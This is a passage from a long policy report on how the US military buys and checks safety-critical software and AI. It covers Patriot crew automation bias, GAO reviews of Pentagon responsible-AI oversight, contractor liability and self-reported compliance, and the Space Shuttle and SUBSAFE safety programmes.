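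These were students with little at stake. A Patriot crew has more training and more to lose, but it also has less time and no reliable gauges to check the computer against. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army over several decades, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at what a Patriot crew has to do, which is to watch a screen for hours while nothing happens and then decide within seconds whether the computer is wrong. He thinks the Army made this worse by training crews mainly in set drills and moving soldiers on before they became experts.

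Orders to be more vigilant are therefore unlikely to help much. The Defense Science Board's task force wanted crews to have more control over the battery, which would mean changing the software and displays as well as the training. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a long discussion, and a crew that hesitates may let through a missile like the one that killed people at Dhahran. A crew could handle both dangers better if it knew which one it was facing, because a night with many friendly aircraft and few missiles needs a different setting from a mass attack.

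Too little training can also backfire. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were civilians answering a survey, so the result may not carry over to soldiers. But an army that plans to give gunners a one-hour course on AI should test whether they catch more of the AI's mistakes afterwards.

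### Who could have told the crews

Hawley reports that operational tests had shown, long before 2003, that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army neither fixed the problem fully nor built it into crews' training. So in both wars, people in the Army had information that the crews did not:

| What the crew needed to know | Who knew it, or could have worked it out | What reached the crew |
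|---|---|---|
| The radar loses a Scud after about 20 hours without a restart | The project office, from the Israeli data | A warning about "very long run times" |
| The software sometimes takes an aircraft for a missile | Army testers, and anyone who read their reports | Training that encouraged trust in the software |
| The criteria for an anti-radiation missile are much wider than the threat from Iraq | The engineers and officials who set them | A missile symbol on the screen |

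Raytheon developed the system, so its engineers very likely knew how the classification worked. The published findings do not establish how clearly they explained its weaknesses to the Army. Raytheon could have met its duty by reporting the test failures to the programme office without the crews ever learning of them. An adequate contract therefore has to cover how such information reaches operators, for example by requiring the supplier to help write the training on false alarms.

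### The Pentagon's AI office

Programme offices now buy products much harder to understand than the Patriot's clock. The Pentagon's central expertise comes mainly from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A 2021 memo described the office's head as the department's senior official for strengthening and integrating its data and AI work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The office first reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but the Pentagon has since moved it down a level, under the chief technology officer.

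Some analysts warned that the move could sideline the department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had helped the office move "much more quickly" and focus on delivery. Both could be right, because an office can deliver AI faster while neglecting the people who check it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined that second job. The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI", and the AI office has overseen it since 2022. In February 2026 the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring after its move, Military Times reports. By then the Pentagon had declared 378 uses of AI. The division does not have to check each one, because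 the armed services have their own staff, but it is supposed to help those staff when they get stuck.

Of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, 29 remained incomplete in April 2026. That count treats minor and major actions alike, and some of the 29 may be nearly finished. A working council that the division had set up to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. This gap is easier to interpret than the count, because officials in four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into difficulties in the meantime that the council could have eased. GAO thought the council could, for example, resolve differences in how offices interpreted the guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

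GAO also surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, which included systems that identify targets automatically. The answers appear in an NPR story, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI.
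- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

Ten projects out of 378 are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department. GAO selected the ten rather than drawing them at random, and even in a random sample, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, so their officials may not yet have had to decide about monitoring.

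The answers about monitoring are more troubling than the fact that six officials had found risks, because finding risks is part of their job. A learned component can become less accurate as its surroundings change, and if nobody is monitoring it, the first person to notice may be a gunner. At the Patriot project office, somebody did receive the users' data and act on it, though not well enough.

The tenets come from a 2021 memo and, as the director of the GAO review told NPR, are not binding in the way a department instruction would be. Most of the projects had taken at least first steps to follow them. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a formal charter and to address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. GAO has been pressing it on related points for years. In June 2023, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* report on acquisitions found that the department had no department-wide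 guidance for buying AI. That December, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* report on the workforce (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who worked on AI or which posts needed AI skills. Without that information, it will struggle to assign an expert to each programme that needs one.

### Buying AI with too few experts

A buyer can know less than its supplier, but it must know enough to write down what it wants, recognise a poor answer and notice when the product gets worse. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how well American agencies manage this. GAO studied 13 AI purchases in depth, four of them by the Pentagon, and read 44 contracts and agreements. It chose the purchases for variety, so the results cannot show how common any problem is. But officials at all five agencies it interviewed said they had too little access to people such as data scientists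 and software engineers.

The shortage of technical expertise causes problems even before a contract is signed. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to decide how to score competing bids because they lacked that expertise. The Pentagon first funded Maven, its flagship project for detecting objects in imagery, without clear written requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs a Maven programme, told GAO that without such requirements it could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. It is adding measures of model performance before it awards further contracts. An agency that cannot make a supplier deliver on time because its requirements are unclear would find it even harder to make that supplier look for hazards.

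Buyers sometimes receive AI they did not ask for. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier included a chatbot as an extra that no requirement called for. That chatbot is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a similar extra in a weapon would be an example of the "hidden AI" that CNAS wants suppliers to disclose.

Agencies can also lose control by buying in a hurry. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to meet a deadline. The contract limited the terms they could add, and they found afterwards that they could not require the supplier to run more tests, which could have told them more about the product.

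The Army's experts did better on the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle with AI to help its small crew find targets. Suppliers proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost the Army more than $500 million a year on top of the vehicles. The Army refused and is looking for cheaper terms. Its experts used their knowledge well, but a buyer can judge a price without understanding the model, and it takes a different kind of expert to judge whether the software will mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

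Most of the contracts GAO studied treated AI as a continuing service. Officials who managed some of the most sophisticated systems thought the quality of the supplier's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. A service contract keeps people who know the model involved after delivery, which should help when the model's accuracy drifts. It can also leave the buyer with no experts of its own, and a supplier that grades its own service has the same conflict of interest as one that writes its own safety evidence. White House guidance offers a partial remedy by recommending that agencies evaluate AI with test data the supplier cannot see, but it exempts national security systems.

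None of the agencies in the study systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI, because their policies did not require it. All four that received recommendations, including the Pentagon, agreed to change this. Until they do, one programme office may repeat a mistake that another has already learned from.

### When an AI writes the code

Suppliers may know less about their products as they let AI models write more of the code. On 8 September 2026 the Pentagon brought in rules for such code in an instruction called *Accelerated Mission Software*. According to MeriTalk, developers remain fully accountable for the security, function and integrity of any code that AI generates or changes. They must treat it as unverified input and review it about as rigorously as human-written code. A human must approve AI-generated changes to anything critical to safety or security. Teams must also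 record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, so that others can later trace which model produced which parts of a product.

Code written by an AI consists of ordinary instructions, unlike a learned component, so traditional safety analysis still works on it. The rules are therefore sound in principle, and under them a contractor cannot excuse a mistake by blaming the AI.

Whether the rules work will depend on the reviewers. An engineer approving a page of plausible code has to reconstruct the reasons for each line, which an engineer who had written it would usually remember, and may have fifty more pages to approve that day. Automation bias could affect reviewers as it affects a Patriot crew. The rules also cover tests that an AI writes. This matters because a model may make the same mistake about a requirement in both the code and the tests, and the faulty code would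 then pass. A programme office can guard against this by having someone else write the tests for safety-critical functions from the requirement alone.

The instruction also tells teams to reuse existing software by default. This saves money, and code with a long record of service may contain fewer mistakes than new code. But reused code still depends on the assumptions made for its first use. The Patriot's clock was good enough for a battery that moved every few hours, but it became dangerous when the Army used the system for a different job. A record of which AI model wrote a program will not reveal such an assumption unless it also includes the conditions the program was designed for.

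### What hiring could fix

Many of these gaps result from a shortage of people, and the Pentagon could close them by hiring. Seven more specialists could keep the council going and advise programme offices. An engineer on a purchasing team could insist on performance measures before the contract is signed, or notice that a product contains a model nobody requested. At Huntsville in 1991, the missing step was one division, one multiplication and a telephone call to ask how long the batteries in Saudi Arabia had been running. Specialists are easier to lose than to hire, as the cuts at the Pentagon's test office showed, so an office needs written records that remain when they leave.

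Operators need some of this expertise too. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that troops must understand the limits of AI systems and recognise when it may be wrong to leave a decision to one. Good instructors can teach the known limits. For the camera-guided gun, they could show crews a mix of pictures that the module gets right and wrong, and measure how many errors each gunner catches.

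Hiring helps much less when the developer itself cannot explain the model. The Patriot's engineers could work out a safe limit from one measurement because they knew that the error grew at a constant rate. They could use eight hours of Israeli data to calculate the error after 20 hours, or 100. If the gun's module misreads one type of ambulance, engineers have no such rule to extrapolate from. Even the best engineer could not work out from that mistake which other vehicles the module will misread, or whether it will do so only at dusk. The engineer could still order more trials near the known failure, keep the module out of untested conditions, and make sure that crews hear about each new error within days.

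He could also have the warning state the limits of the testing. An instruction such as "do not rely on the module in snow" covers a danger that testers have found, and a crew may take it to mean that the module is reliable in all other conditions. It would be better to list the places, seasons and vehicles that the tests covered, and to tell gunners to treat the module's reliability outside them as unknown. This is harder for the gunner, who has to notice when he has left the tested conditions, possibly while under fire. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a language model helps to choose targets.

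## What a contractor stands to lose if it gets safety wrong

A contractor that pays for extra tests may find a fault, which it then has to report and probably repair. Whether it gains from testing depends partly on what it would lose if an undiscovered fault killed someone. Most manufacturers would expect to be sued. American law protects defence contractors from many such lawsuits, but can punish them heavily for lying to the government about what they sell it.

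### Whom a soldier can sue

American service members generally cannot sue the government over faulty equipment. Congress allows people to sue the government for federal employees' negligence, but in *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court excluded service members' injuries "incident to service". Injured members and their families receive benefits instead, without having to prove fault. So a family that wants a court to decide whether a weapon was badly designed has to sue the supplier.

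The father of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, did this after his son drowned in a crash off Virginia in 1983. Boyle had survived the impact but could not get out. His father argued that United Technologies, whose Sikorsky division built the helicopter, had designed the escape hatch badly, because it opened outwards against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it can show three things:

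1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The Court sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether Sikorsky had met this test. Suppliers that meet it have largely escaped liability since then, according to *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2025).

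The majority reasoned that officials must weigh a helicopter's safety against its combat performance, and that federal law generally bars lawsuits over such judgements. It also reasoned that if juries could hold a contractor liable for a design the military chose, suppliers would raise their prices or refuse the work. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Congress had resisted a long campaign by contractors for protection from these lawsuits.

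### No legal duty to look

The Court included the duty to warn because the defence would otherwise have rewarded firms for hiding what they knew. But the duty covers only dangers the supplier knows about, and federal appeals courts have generally taken this to mean actual knowledge, not what a careful firm should have found. A supplier that searched thoroughly and missed a hazard therefore gets the same protection as one that never searched. By contrast, a court can hold an ordinary manufacturer liable for a danger that reasonable testing would have revealed.

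The supplier of the armoured vehicle's target-recognition module therefore knows of no ambulance problem to warn about until it tests the module with ambulances. If the module fails that test, the supplier has to tell the programme office and may have to pay for retraining and a late delivery. In the invented example of the faulty interlock, the firm on a fixed-price contract would repair the fault only if an accident would cost it more than $70 million. The contractor defence makes such a large loss less likely.

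The government contractor defence gives firms a reason to share what they have found. If a supplier reports a hazard and an official approves the design anyway, the approval helps to protect the supplier, but only if the official made a real decision. In 1989 a federal appeals court refused to let General Dynamics use the defence after Navy divers died in a submarine's diving chamber, because the Navy had approved the drawings without a substantive review. The defence doesn't require firms to look for hazards, but a programme office can order specific trials in the contract. A firm that skips them breaks its contract, even if it knew of no hazard.

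### What the government approves when it buys a learned component

Suppose the gun fires on an ambulance carrying American medics because the module marked it as an enemy vehicle, and the medics' families sue. The contract required the module to classify at least 95 per cent of vehicles correctly in a set of test pictures. The supplier would argue that the Army had approved this specification and that the module met it, since 95 per cent accuracy allows one mistake in 20. The families would answer that the Army had approved only an average accuracy, and that the supplier alone had chosen the training pictures, which included no ambulances.

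*Boyle* itself supports the families. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number that happen to have hatches that open outwards. The government has made no decision about the hatch, so the reason for protecting the supplier does not apply. A commercial AI model that an integrator picks from a developer's price list looks much like the stock helicopter. *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, a legal analysis of AI companies' work in national security, predicts that using the defence for AI systems will cause significant litigation.

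The families could also cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Winston Hencely, a former soldier, sued the military contractor Fluor after one of its employees wounded him in a 2016 suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), Hencely alleged, largely from the Army's own investigation, that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as Army policy required. Two lower courts rejected his claims because Fluor was working under military command in wartime. Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* reports that the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, so his lawsuit can proceed.

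Another law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al*, explains that *Boyle* now protects a contractor only if the government directed it to do what the victim complains of. An army that orders a target-recognition module is unlikely to have directed the supplier to leave out ambulances. But Hencely's case was about supervising a worker, so it is still uncertain how courts will apply the ruling to weapon design.

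This uncertainty could make suppliers more open. A firm that wants legal protection could ask the Army to review its training data, its failed tests and its error rates for each type of vehicle before approving the module. It could also give a warning such as "the module may misidentify unfamiliar vehicles", which covers almost every possible error but would not help a gunner. A court would have to decide whether such a warning was enough. If the developer, the integrator and the prime contractor each know a different part of the problem, all three may be able to say truthfully that they did not know of the danger.

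Courts would dismiss many victims' claims before considering these arguments. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed claims against the makers of the Aegis combat system over an Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* had shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The court ruled that the claims arose from combat, a ground that *Hencely* may have weakened. The same year another appeals court dismissed a case about the Phalanx, an automated gun meant to protect ships from missiles, because it decided that a trial would reveal military secrets. The plaintiffs had blamed defects in the gun after Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors aboard the USS *Stark* in 1987.

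### What false statements cost

Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its loss from a firm that cheats it, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who exposes the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The Act applies to firms that knew a claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly ignored the truth. A supplier that never looked for a hazard may keep its protection under *Boyle*, but it could owe large sums under this Act if it told the government it had looked.

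The statement must be false and must matter to the government's decision to pay. A programme office therefore gains little from a supplier's general declaration that it knows of no hazards. It would do better to make the supplier certify which trials it ran, on which version of the module, and with what results.

Most of the recent cases involving military software concern cybersecurity. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, would pay $4.6 million over false claims about its security. In May Raytheon, its parent company RTX and a firm called Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million. The government alleged that Raytheon had used a computer system without the required protections for work on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts. RTX's sales come to about $8.4 million an hour, so the money alone was hardly a deterrent. Nightwing had bought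 the business involved only after the alleged violations. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises anyone buying a military supplier to check that its past compliance statements were accurate.

Bradken, a foundry company, also agreed in 2020 to pay $10.9 million because its director of metallurgy had for decades faked the results of strength tests on steel for Navy submarines. A judge sentenced her to two and a half years in prison. Prosecutors generally have to prove that someone lied knowingly, which is difficult in a large company where many people each know a little. The criminal case against Boeing over the 737 MAX ended without the company going to trial.

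The government can also suspend a firm from new contracts, or debar it, usually for up to three years. This could destroy a small supplier, but the military cannot easily do without a large one. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units for about 20 months because Boeing employees had obtained a rival's documents, but it made exceptions when it needed rockets. Firms with real competitors may worry more about losing the next order. Microsoft lost its lead role on the Army headset to Anduril after soldiers reported that the device made them ill.

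### How accurate suppliers' own declarations were

Nobody publishes how often suppliers skip safety work. The closest thing to a measured compliance rate comes from cybersecurity, where for years the Pentagon gave suppliers a list of requirements and mostly relied on suppliers' own declarations that they complied.

NIST SP 800-171, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists 110 requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings. Companies had to comply by the end of 2017. A timeline from the Defense Contract Management Agency (2020), which carries out the government's assessments, shows that its assessment centre began a pilot only in June 2019.

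A company's score starts at 110 and drops by one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on the requirement's importance. The lowest possible score is −203. The DoD (2020) scoring method gives a self-assessed score only "Low" confidence. Government assessors can produce a more reliable score by examining the company's documents or by checking that its protections work.

In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that companies did not consistently implement cybersecurity requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Assessments reported around the same time showed that, among companies that knew about the rules and wanted to follow them, the average company had fully implemented only 39 per cent of the requirements, and none had implemented all of them. Companies that had not read the rules probably did worse.

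A contractor's declared score can be far from the truth. MORSECORP gave itself 104 points in January 2021, but in July 2022 an outside consultant calculated its score as −142. The company did not correct the official record until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. This extreme case came to light through a fraud investigation, so it does not show how large the gap typically is. Measuring that would require declared scores and government scores for the same random sample of companies. The Pentagon has both scores for companies it has inspected, but does not appear to have published a comparison of them.

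Suppliers have also become less sure of their own scores. In a 2026 survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, their average score was 51, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A company with that score would be missing at least a dozen requirements. Of the respondents, 65 per cent had high confidence in their self-assessed readiness, down from 89 per cent in 2025 and 94 per cent in 2024. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that scores had nevertheless risen. Confidence may have fallen because the prospect of an outside check made companies examine themselves more honestly, or because different companies answered the survey. Among suppliers that had already undergone an outside assessment, 63 per cent said they had passed at the first attempt, according to MeriTalk. Nearly all had paid for outside help to prepare.

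### Outside assessment and the pause

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether suppliers met requirements that already applied to them. Level 1 covers basic contract information and lets firms assess themselves. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and Level 3 adds 24 more for the most critical information. The Pentagon expected 35 per cent of its suppliers to need an outside assessment at Level 2 and only 2 per cent to be able to assess themselves at that level, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). GAO counted about 200,000 suppliers, so about 70,000 would have needed an outside assessment every three years.

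The Pentagon stopped the programme before most of those assessments became compulsory. The table compares the original schedule, from MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, with the position in November 2026:

| Planned start | What contracts would require | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 10 November 2026 | Outside assessment at Level 2 | Suspended on 13 July |
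| 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |
| 2028 | All levels in all relevant contracts | Suspended |

In September the Department of War ordered its contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts as well. The 110 requirements still apply, and the department still plans some government-led assessments, but most suppliers again declare their own compliance.

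The Pentagon argued that the cost was driving innovative firms out of defence work. Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that small suppliers had also complained of long waits for auditors. At a House hearing in November, the head of a five-person company testified that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessment and any necessary repairs. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that, without asking for a lower standard, he wanted the department to mark more clearly which information needed protection so that fewer companies would have to pay.

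The department's figures suggest that outside assessment accounts for only part of the cost. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for small businesses that need an outside assessment and $388,600 for those that can assess themselves. Self-assessment would still cost about two-thirds as much. Much of that money presumably pays for the security measures themselves, which suppliers have been required to have since 2017. If so, the pause may save the most money for firms that never put those measures in place.

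Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the pause by saying that "Compliance doesn't equal security". An assessment shows only how a company was doing on the day it was assessed. A self-assessment has the same weakness, and is weaker still because the company judges its own work.

Contractors still face legal and commercial pressure during the pause in the Defense Department's cyber certification programme. The lawyers Ramish and Prince warn in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that firms could face greater liability under the False Claims Act during the pause, because they must keep affirming their own compliance to remain eligible for contracts. Many prime contractors also still want proof of compliance from their subcontractors. In a summer survey by the assessment company Redspin, only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors said they were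 relaxing their requirements for subcontractors, and another 39.5 per cent had not decided, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

A Pentagon task force outlined possible reforms in October, including a narrower restart of outside assessments, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*. The department had approved none of them by the end of the month, and the pause was still in force at the hearing on 18 November.

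### How far this applies to safety

Cybersecurity is in some ways an easy test for suppliers, because they have a published list of 110 requirements and an assessor can check, for example, whether employees need a second proof of identity to log in. Nobody can list every vehicle that a target-recognition module will misread. If many firms fail to follow a known list, they are unlikely to do better when they must work out for themselves what to look for. The cybersecurity figures may therefore overstate how reliable suppliers would be with poorly understood software.

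But firms may take a hazard that could kill someone more seriously than a rule about protecting documents. A machinist who neglects a password rule might still refuse to ship a cracked part. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, and many have no security specialist, whereas a prime contractor building a combat vehicle employs safety engineers. Some of the failures also came from unclear instructions about which information needed protection.

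The case of Bradken's metallurgist makes it hard to rely on this. She falsely passed steel for submarines, where a weak hull could drown the whole crew. She explained this partly by saying she thought it was "stupid" of the Navy to require some of the tests at −100 degrees Fahrenheit. She had come to see a safety test as pointless paperwork. The Nimrod's safety case involved a similar mistake, the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

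Outside assessors could have caught Bradken by repeating a sample of the tests. They could also repeat a sample of the tests on the gun's module, and check that the supplier had run every trial it claimed and reported every failure. But they could not use a standard list to decide which trials the supplier should have run. They would need to know the vehicle, its likely surroundings and how similar modules have failed.

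## Cases where contractors kept complex military and space software safe

The best public evidence for the optimist's case comes from three programmes in which firms did the work properly and got good results: the flight software of NASA's Space Shuttle, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarines, and a system that stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The shuttle was a civilian project and SUBSAFE mostly covers hulls and pipes, but both depended on contractors that also build weapons. These programmes show that good results are possible, but not how common they are, because people study them for having gone well.

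### One program for one spacecraft

IBM's federal division wrote the shuttle's main flight software. Loral bought the division in 1994 and soon sold it to Lockheed Martin. Four identical computers ran the same program and compared their results, while a fifth held a backup program written by another contractor, Rockwell. During some parts of a flight, losing control for 120 milliseconds could have destroyed the shuttle, according to a manager of the backup software in SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross*.

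In 1996 the journalist Charles Fishman, in *They Write the Right Stuff*, called the space shuttle's 420,000-line main program "bug-free". The last three versions had contained one error each and the last 11 had contained 17 in total, while he put the figure for a commercial program of similar complexity at 5,000. The group responsible for the program employed 260 people and cost $35 million a year, or about $83 per line each year. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, put NASA's full cost of developing and checking the shuttle's software at about $100 million a year in the early 1990s.

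Much of that money paid for work other than programming. NASA and the contractor spent about the first third of the process agreeing in writing on exactly what the program should do, before anyone wrote code. When they added satellite navigation, they changed 6,366 lines of code and wrote 2,500 pages of specifications for the change.

The programmers and the people who checked their work reported to different bosses. The programmers tried to leave no faults for the checkers, who looked for as many as they could find. According to Fishman, the group found 85 per cent of its errors before formal testing and 99.9 per cent before it delivered the program to NASA.

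After each error, the team corrected the fault, worked out how it had got past every earlier check, changed the check that should have caught it, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults. During crew training, for example, the software that moved the shuttle's robotic arm stopped because of a rounding mistake. The fault was minor, but the team found the same kind of calculation in eight other places. Seven were harmless, but the eighth helped to point the main antenna and could have cut off contact with the ground at a critical time.

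Managers did not punish individuals for mistakes, which made it easier to admit them. Before each flight, the group's senior technical manager signed a document certifying that the software would not endanger the shuttle.

### The errors that got through

The program was never bug-free. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, praises the work but calls claims that the software had no bugs untrue. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) counted 16 errors in released versions since 1981 that could have destroyed the shuttle or killed its crew. Eight were in code that flew, though none took effect in flight. Another 12 less serious errors did appear in flight. Three threatened the mission, and crews worked around the other nine.

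James Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, published a more detailed history. He had worked on the software since before the first flight, and his counts differ slightly from the Council's. When the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, the main program still contained more than 300 errors that engineers would discover over the next 25 years. The table lists some of the faults that came closest to causing harm:

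| Found | What was wrong | How it came to light | Earlier flights with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | The backup computer could not start up in step with the other four | Countdown to the first launch | None |
| September 1981 | All four main computers froze if the last two engines failed about a second apart | Crew training in a simulator | 1 |
| August 1984 | Commands to drop the boosters and fuel tank could go out with the wrong timing | A hardware test shortly before launch | None, but one aborted launch |
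| March 1986 | Steering jets could lose their fuel supply during an emergency | Work on a later version | At least 24 |
| May 1992 | The rendezvous program could not calculate an engine firing | Failure in orbit | Unknown |

The March 1986 fault exposed a weakness in the team's best rule. After the simulator computers froze in 1981, the team searched the program for other procedures that could fail if interrupted. That search should have found the steering-jet fault, which was in the same part of the program. Orr's account suggests that someone examined the relevant variable but explained it away because the requirements for emergencies were confusing. The backup program could not have saved the crew, since the jets would still have had no fuel. Luck protected the crews, because the fault mattered only if a second engine failed during one particular second and a half of an emergency.

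Another fault appeared in May 1992, when the crew of *Endeavour* were trying to catch a stranded satellite. The rendezvous program failed because it compared numbers stored with different precision, and Mission Control sent up a value that got round the problem. Intermetrics, a contractor that NASA paid to check the software independently, had already searched for this kind of mismatch and found more than 3,400 places where it might occur. To save money, the shuttle programme had then limited the detailed analysis to functions it classed as critical to safety, which did not include the rendezvous program. The Council thought Intermetrics might well have found the fault if it had been allowed to continue.

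NASA was an unusually careful buyer, but it still planned to save money by ending the independent checks, which cost $3.2 million a year, or about 3 per cent of the software bill. Its contractor's excellent record probably made the saving look reasonable. NASA kept the checks after the Council objected.

### How much the flight record proves

The shuttle flew 135 times without being destroyed by a software error. That record alone shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that software errors would destroy fewer than about one flight in 45. For the last flights, NASA's risk analysts estimated a much lower risk of a catastrophic software error during the climb to orbit, about one in 4,400. Their estimate depends on their model and on what engineers knew about the errors, because 135 flights are too few to measure a risk that small.

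The history of those errors is therefore better evidence than the absence of a crash. Orr found no case after flights resumed in 1988 in which engineers discovered a life-threatening error that had already flown in the main program. The team kept looking for 23 years, with better simulators than before, and would probably have found some if many had remained.

Orr counts 17 life-threatening errors in released versions of the shuttle software. Engineers found ten by running the program and seven by analysing it without running it. The second method depends on code that a person can read. A firm that applied the shuttle team's rules to a learned target-recognition module could still test it in simulators, but it would lose the method that found those seven errors.

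The backup program is mixed evidence for the value of redundancy. It took over successfully when the simulator computers froze in 1981, and by 1996 no crew had needed it in flight, according to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). But the fault that stopped the first countdown lay in how the main computers started up alongside the backup, according to an article by NASA's Jack Garman, excerpted by the NASA Office of Logic Design. Intermetrics later reported four life-threatening problems between the two programs, one of which could have shut down all the main engines. Perrow and Sagan would have expected an added safeguard to cause such problems. The team found them on the ground, however, which supports the optimist's reply that careful people can manage the extra complexity.

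### Submarines that stay watertight

The USS *Thresher* sank in April 1963 during deep-diving tests off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people on board. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships, says a pipe carrying seawater probably failed and flooded the engine room. The Navy had no proper guide to submarine safety, so it reviewed its designs and set up SUBSAFE, a submarine safety programme.

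The programme is deliberately limited to keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. It does not cover weapons, the reactor or whether the submarine can complete its mission. The Navy can therefore limit its strictest rules to the hull, pipes, valves and controls needed for this.

Each part inside the boundary needs a record of what it is made of, who worked on it and which tests it passed. An experienced welder's assurance that a joint is sound does not count without an inspection record that someone else can check. If a shipyard opens a certified pipe for repairs, it has to document the work and restore the certification before the submarine dives without restrictions again.

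The manager who has to deliver the submarine on time cannot relax these requirements alone. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given as testimony to Congress, describes the admiral's own engineering office as the authority for the programme's technical requirements. A third group audits the shipyards and each submarine. So a manager under pressure would need to persuade two other offices, neither of which gains from an early delivery.

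Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It has lost one since, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. J. Clarke Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, wrote that no certified submarine had been lost in its first 50 years. SUBSAFE does not account for all of this decline, because submarines, steel and training also improved, and several of the earlier losses happened under the strain of the Second World War. But the decline is large, and the Navy kept sending submarines deep throughout.

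The records are only as reliable as the people who make them, as Bradken's faked steel tests showed. The Navy also worries that success may lead people who have never seen a submarine sink to treat the rules as mere paperwork.

### What a pipe can teach about software

A buyer could copy most of SUBSAFE's organisation for software, because those practices do not depend on the product being physical. It could identify the functions that can kill someone, demand a test record for each, give a separate office authority over the requirements, and require recertification after every update, as SUBSAFE does after work that opens a certified pipe.

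The evidence itself does not transfer to software as easily. An inspector can X-ray a weld and compare it with a known standard, and a pipe that passes a pressure test will normally hold at slightly lower pressures. Software that works in one case may fail in a similar one. The Patriot battery's clock worked well for a few hours but failed after a day, and an image-recognition module may identify a truck correctly until the angle of the sunlight changes.

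Most software faults are mistakes in the design, so every copy of the program has them. Inspectors therefore can't find these faults by comparing copies, as a shipyard can compare one valve with a better one. The shuttle's rendezvous program matched its specification and passed all its tests before flight. It failed because the specification was wrong, which a complete set of quality records would not have revealed.

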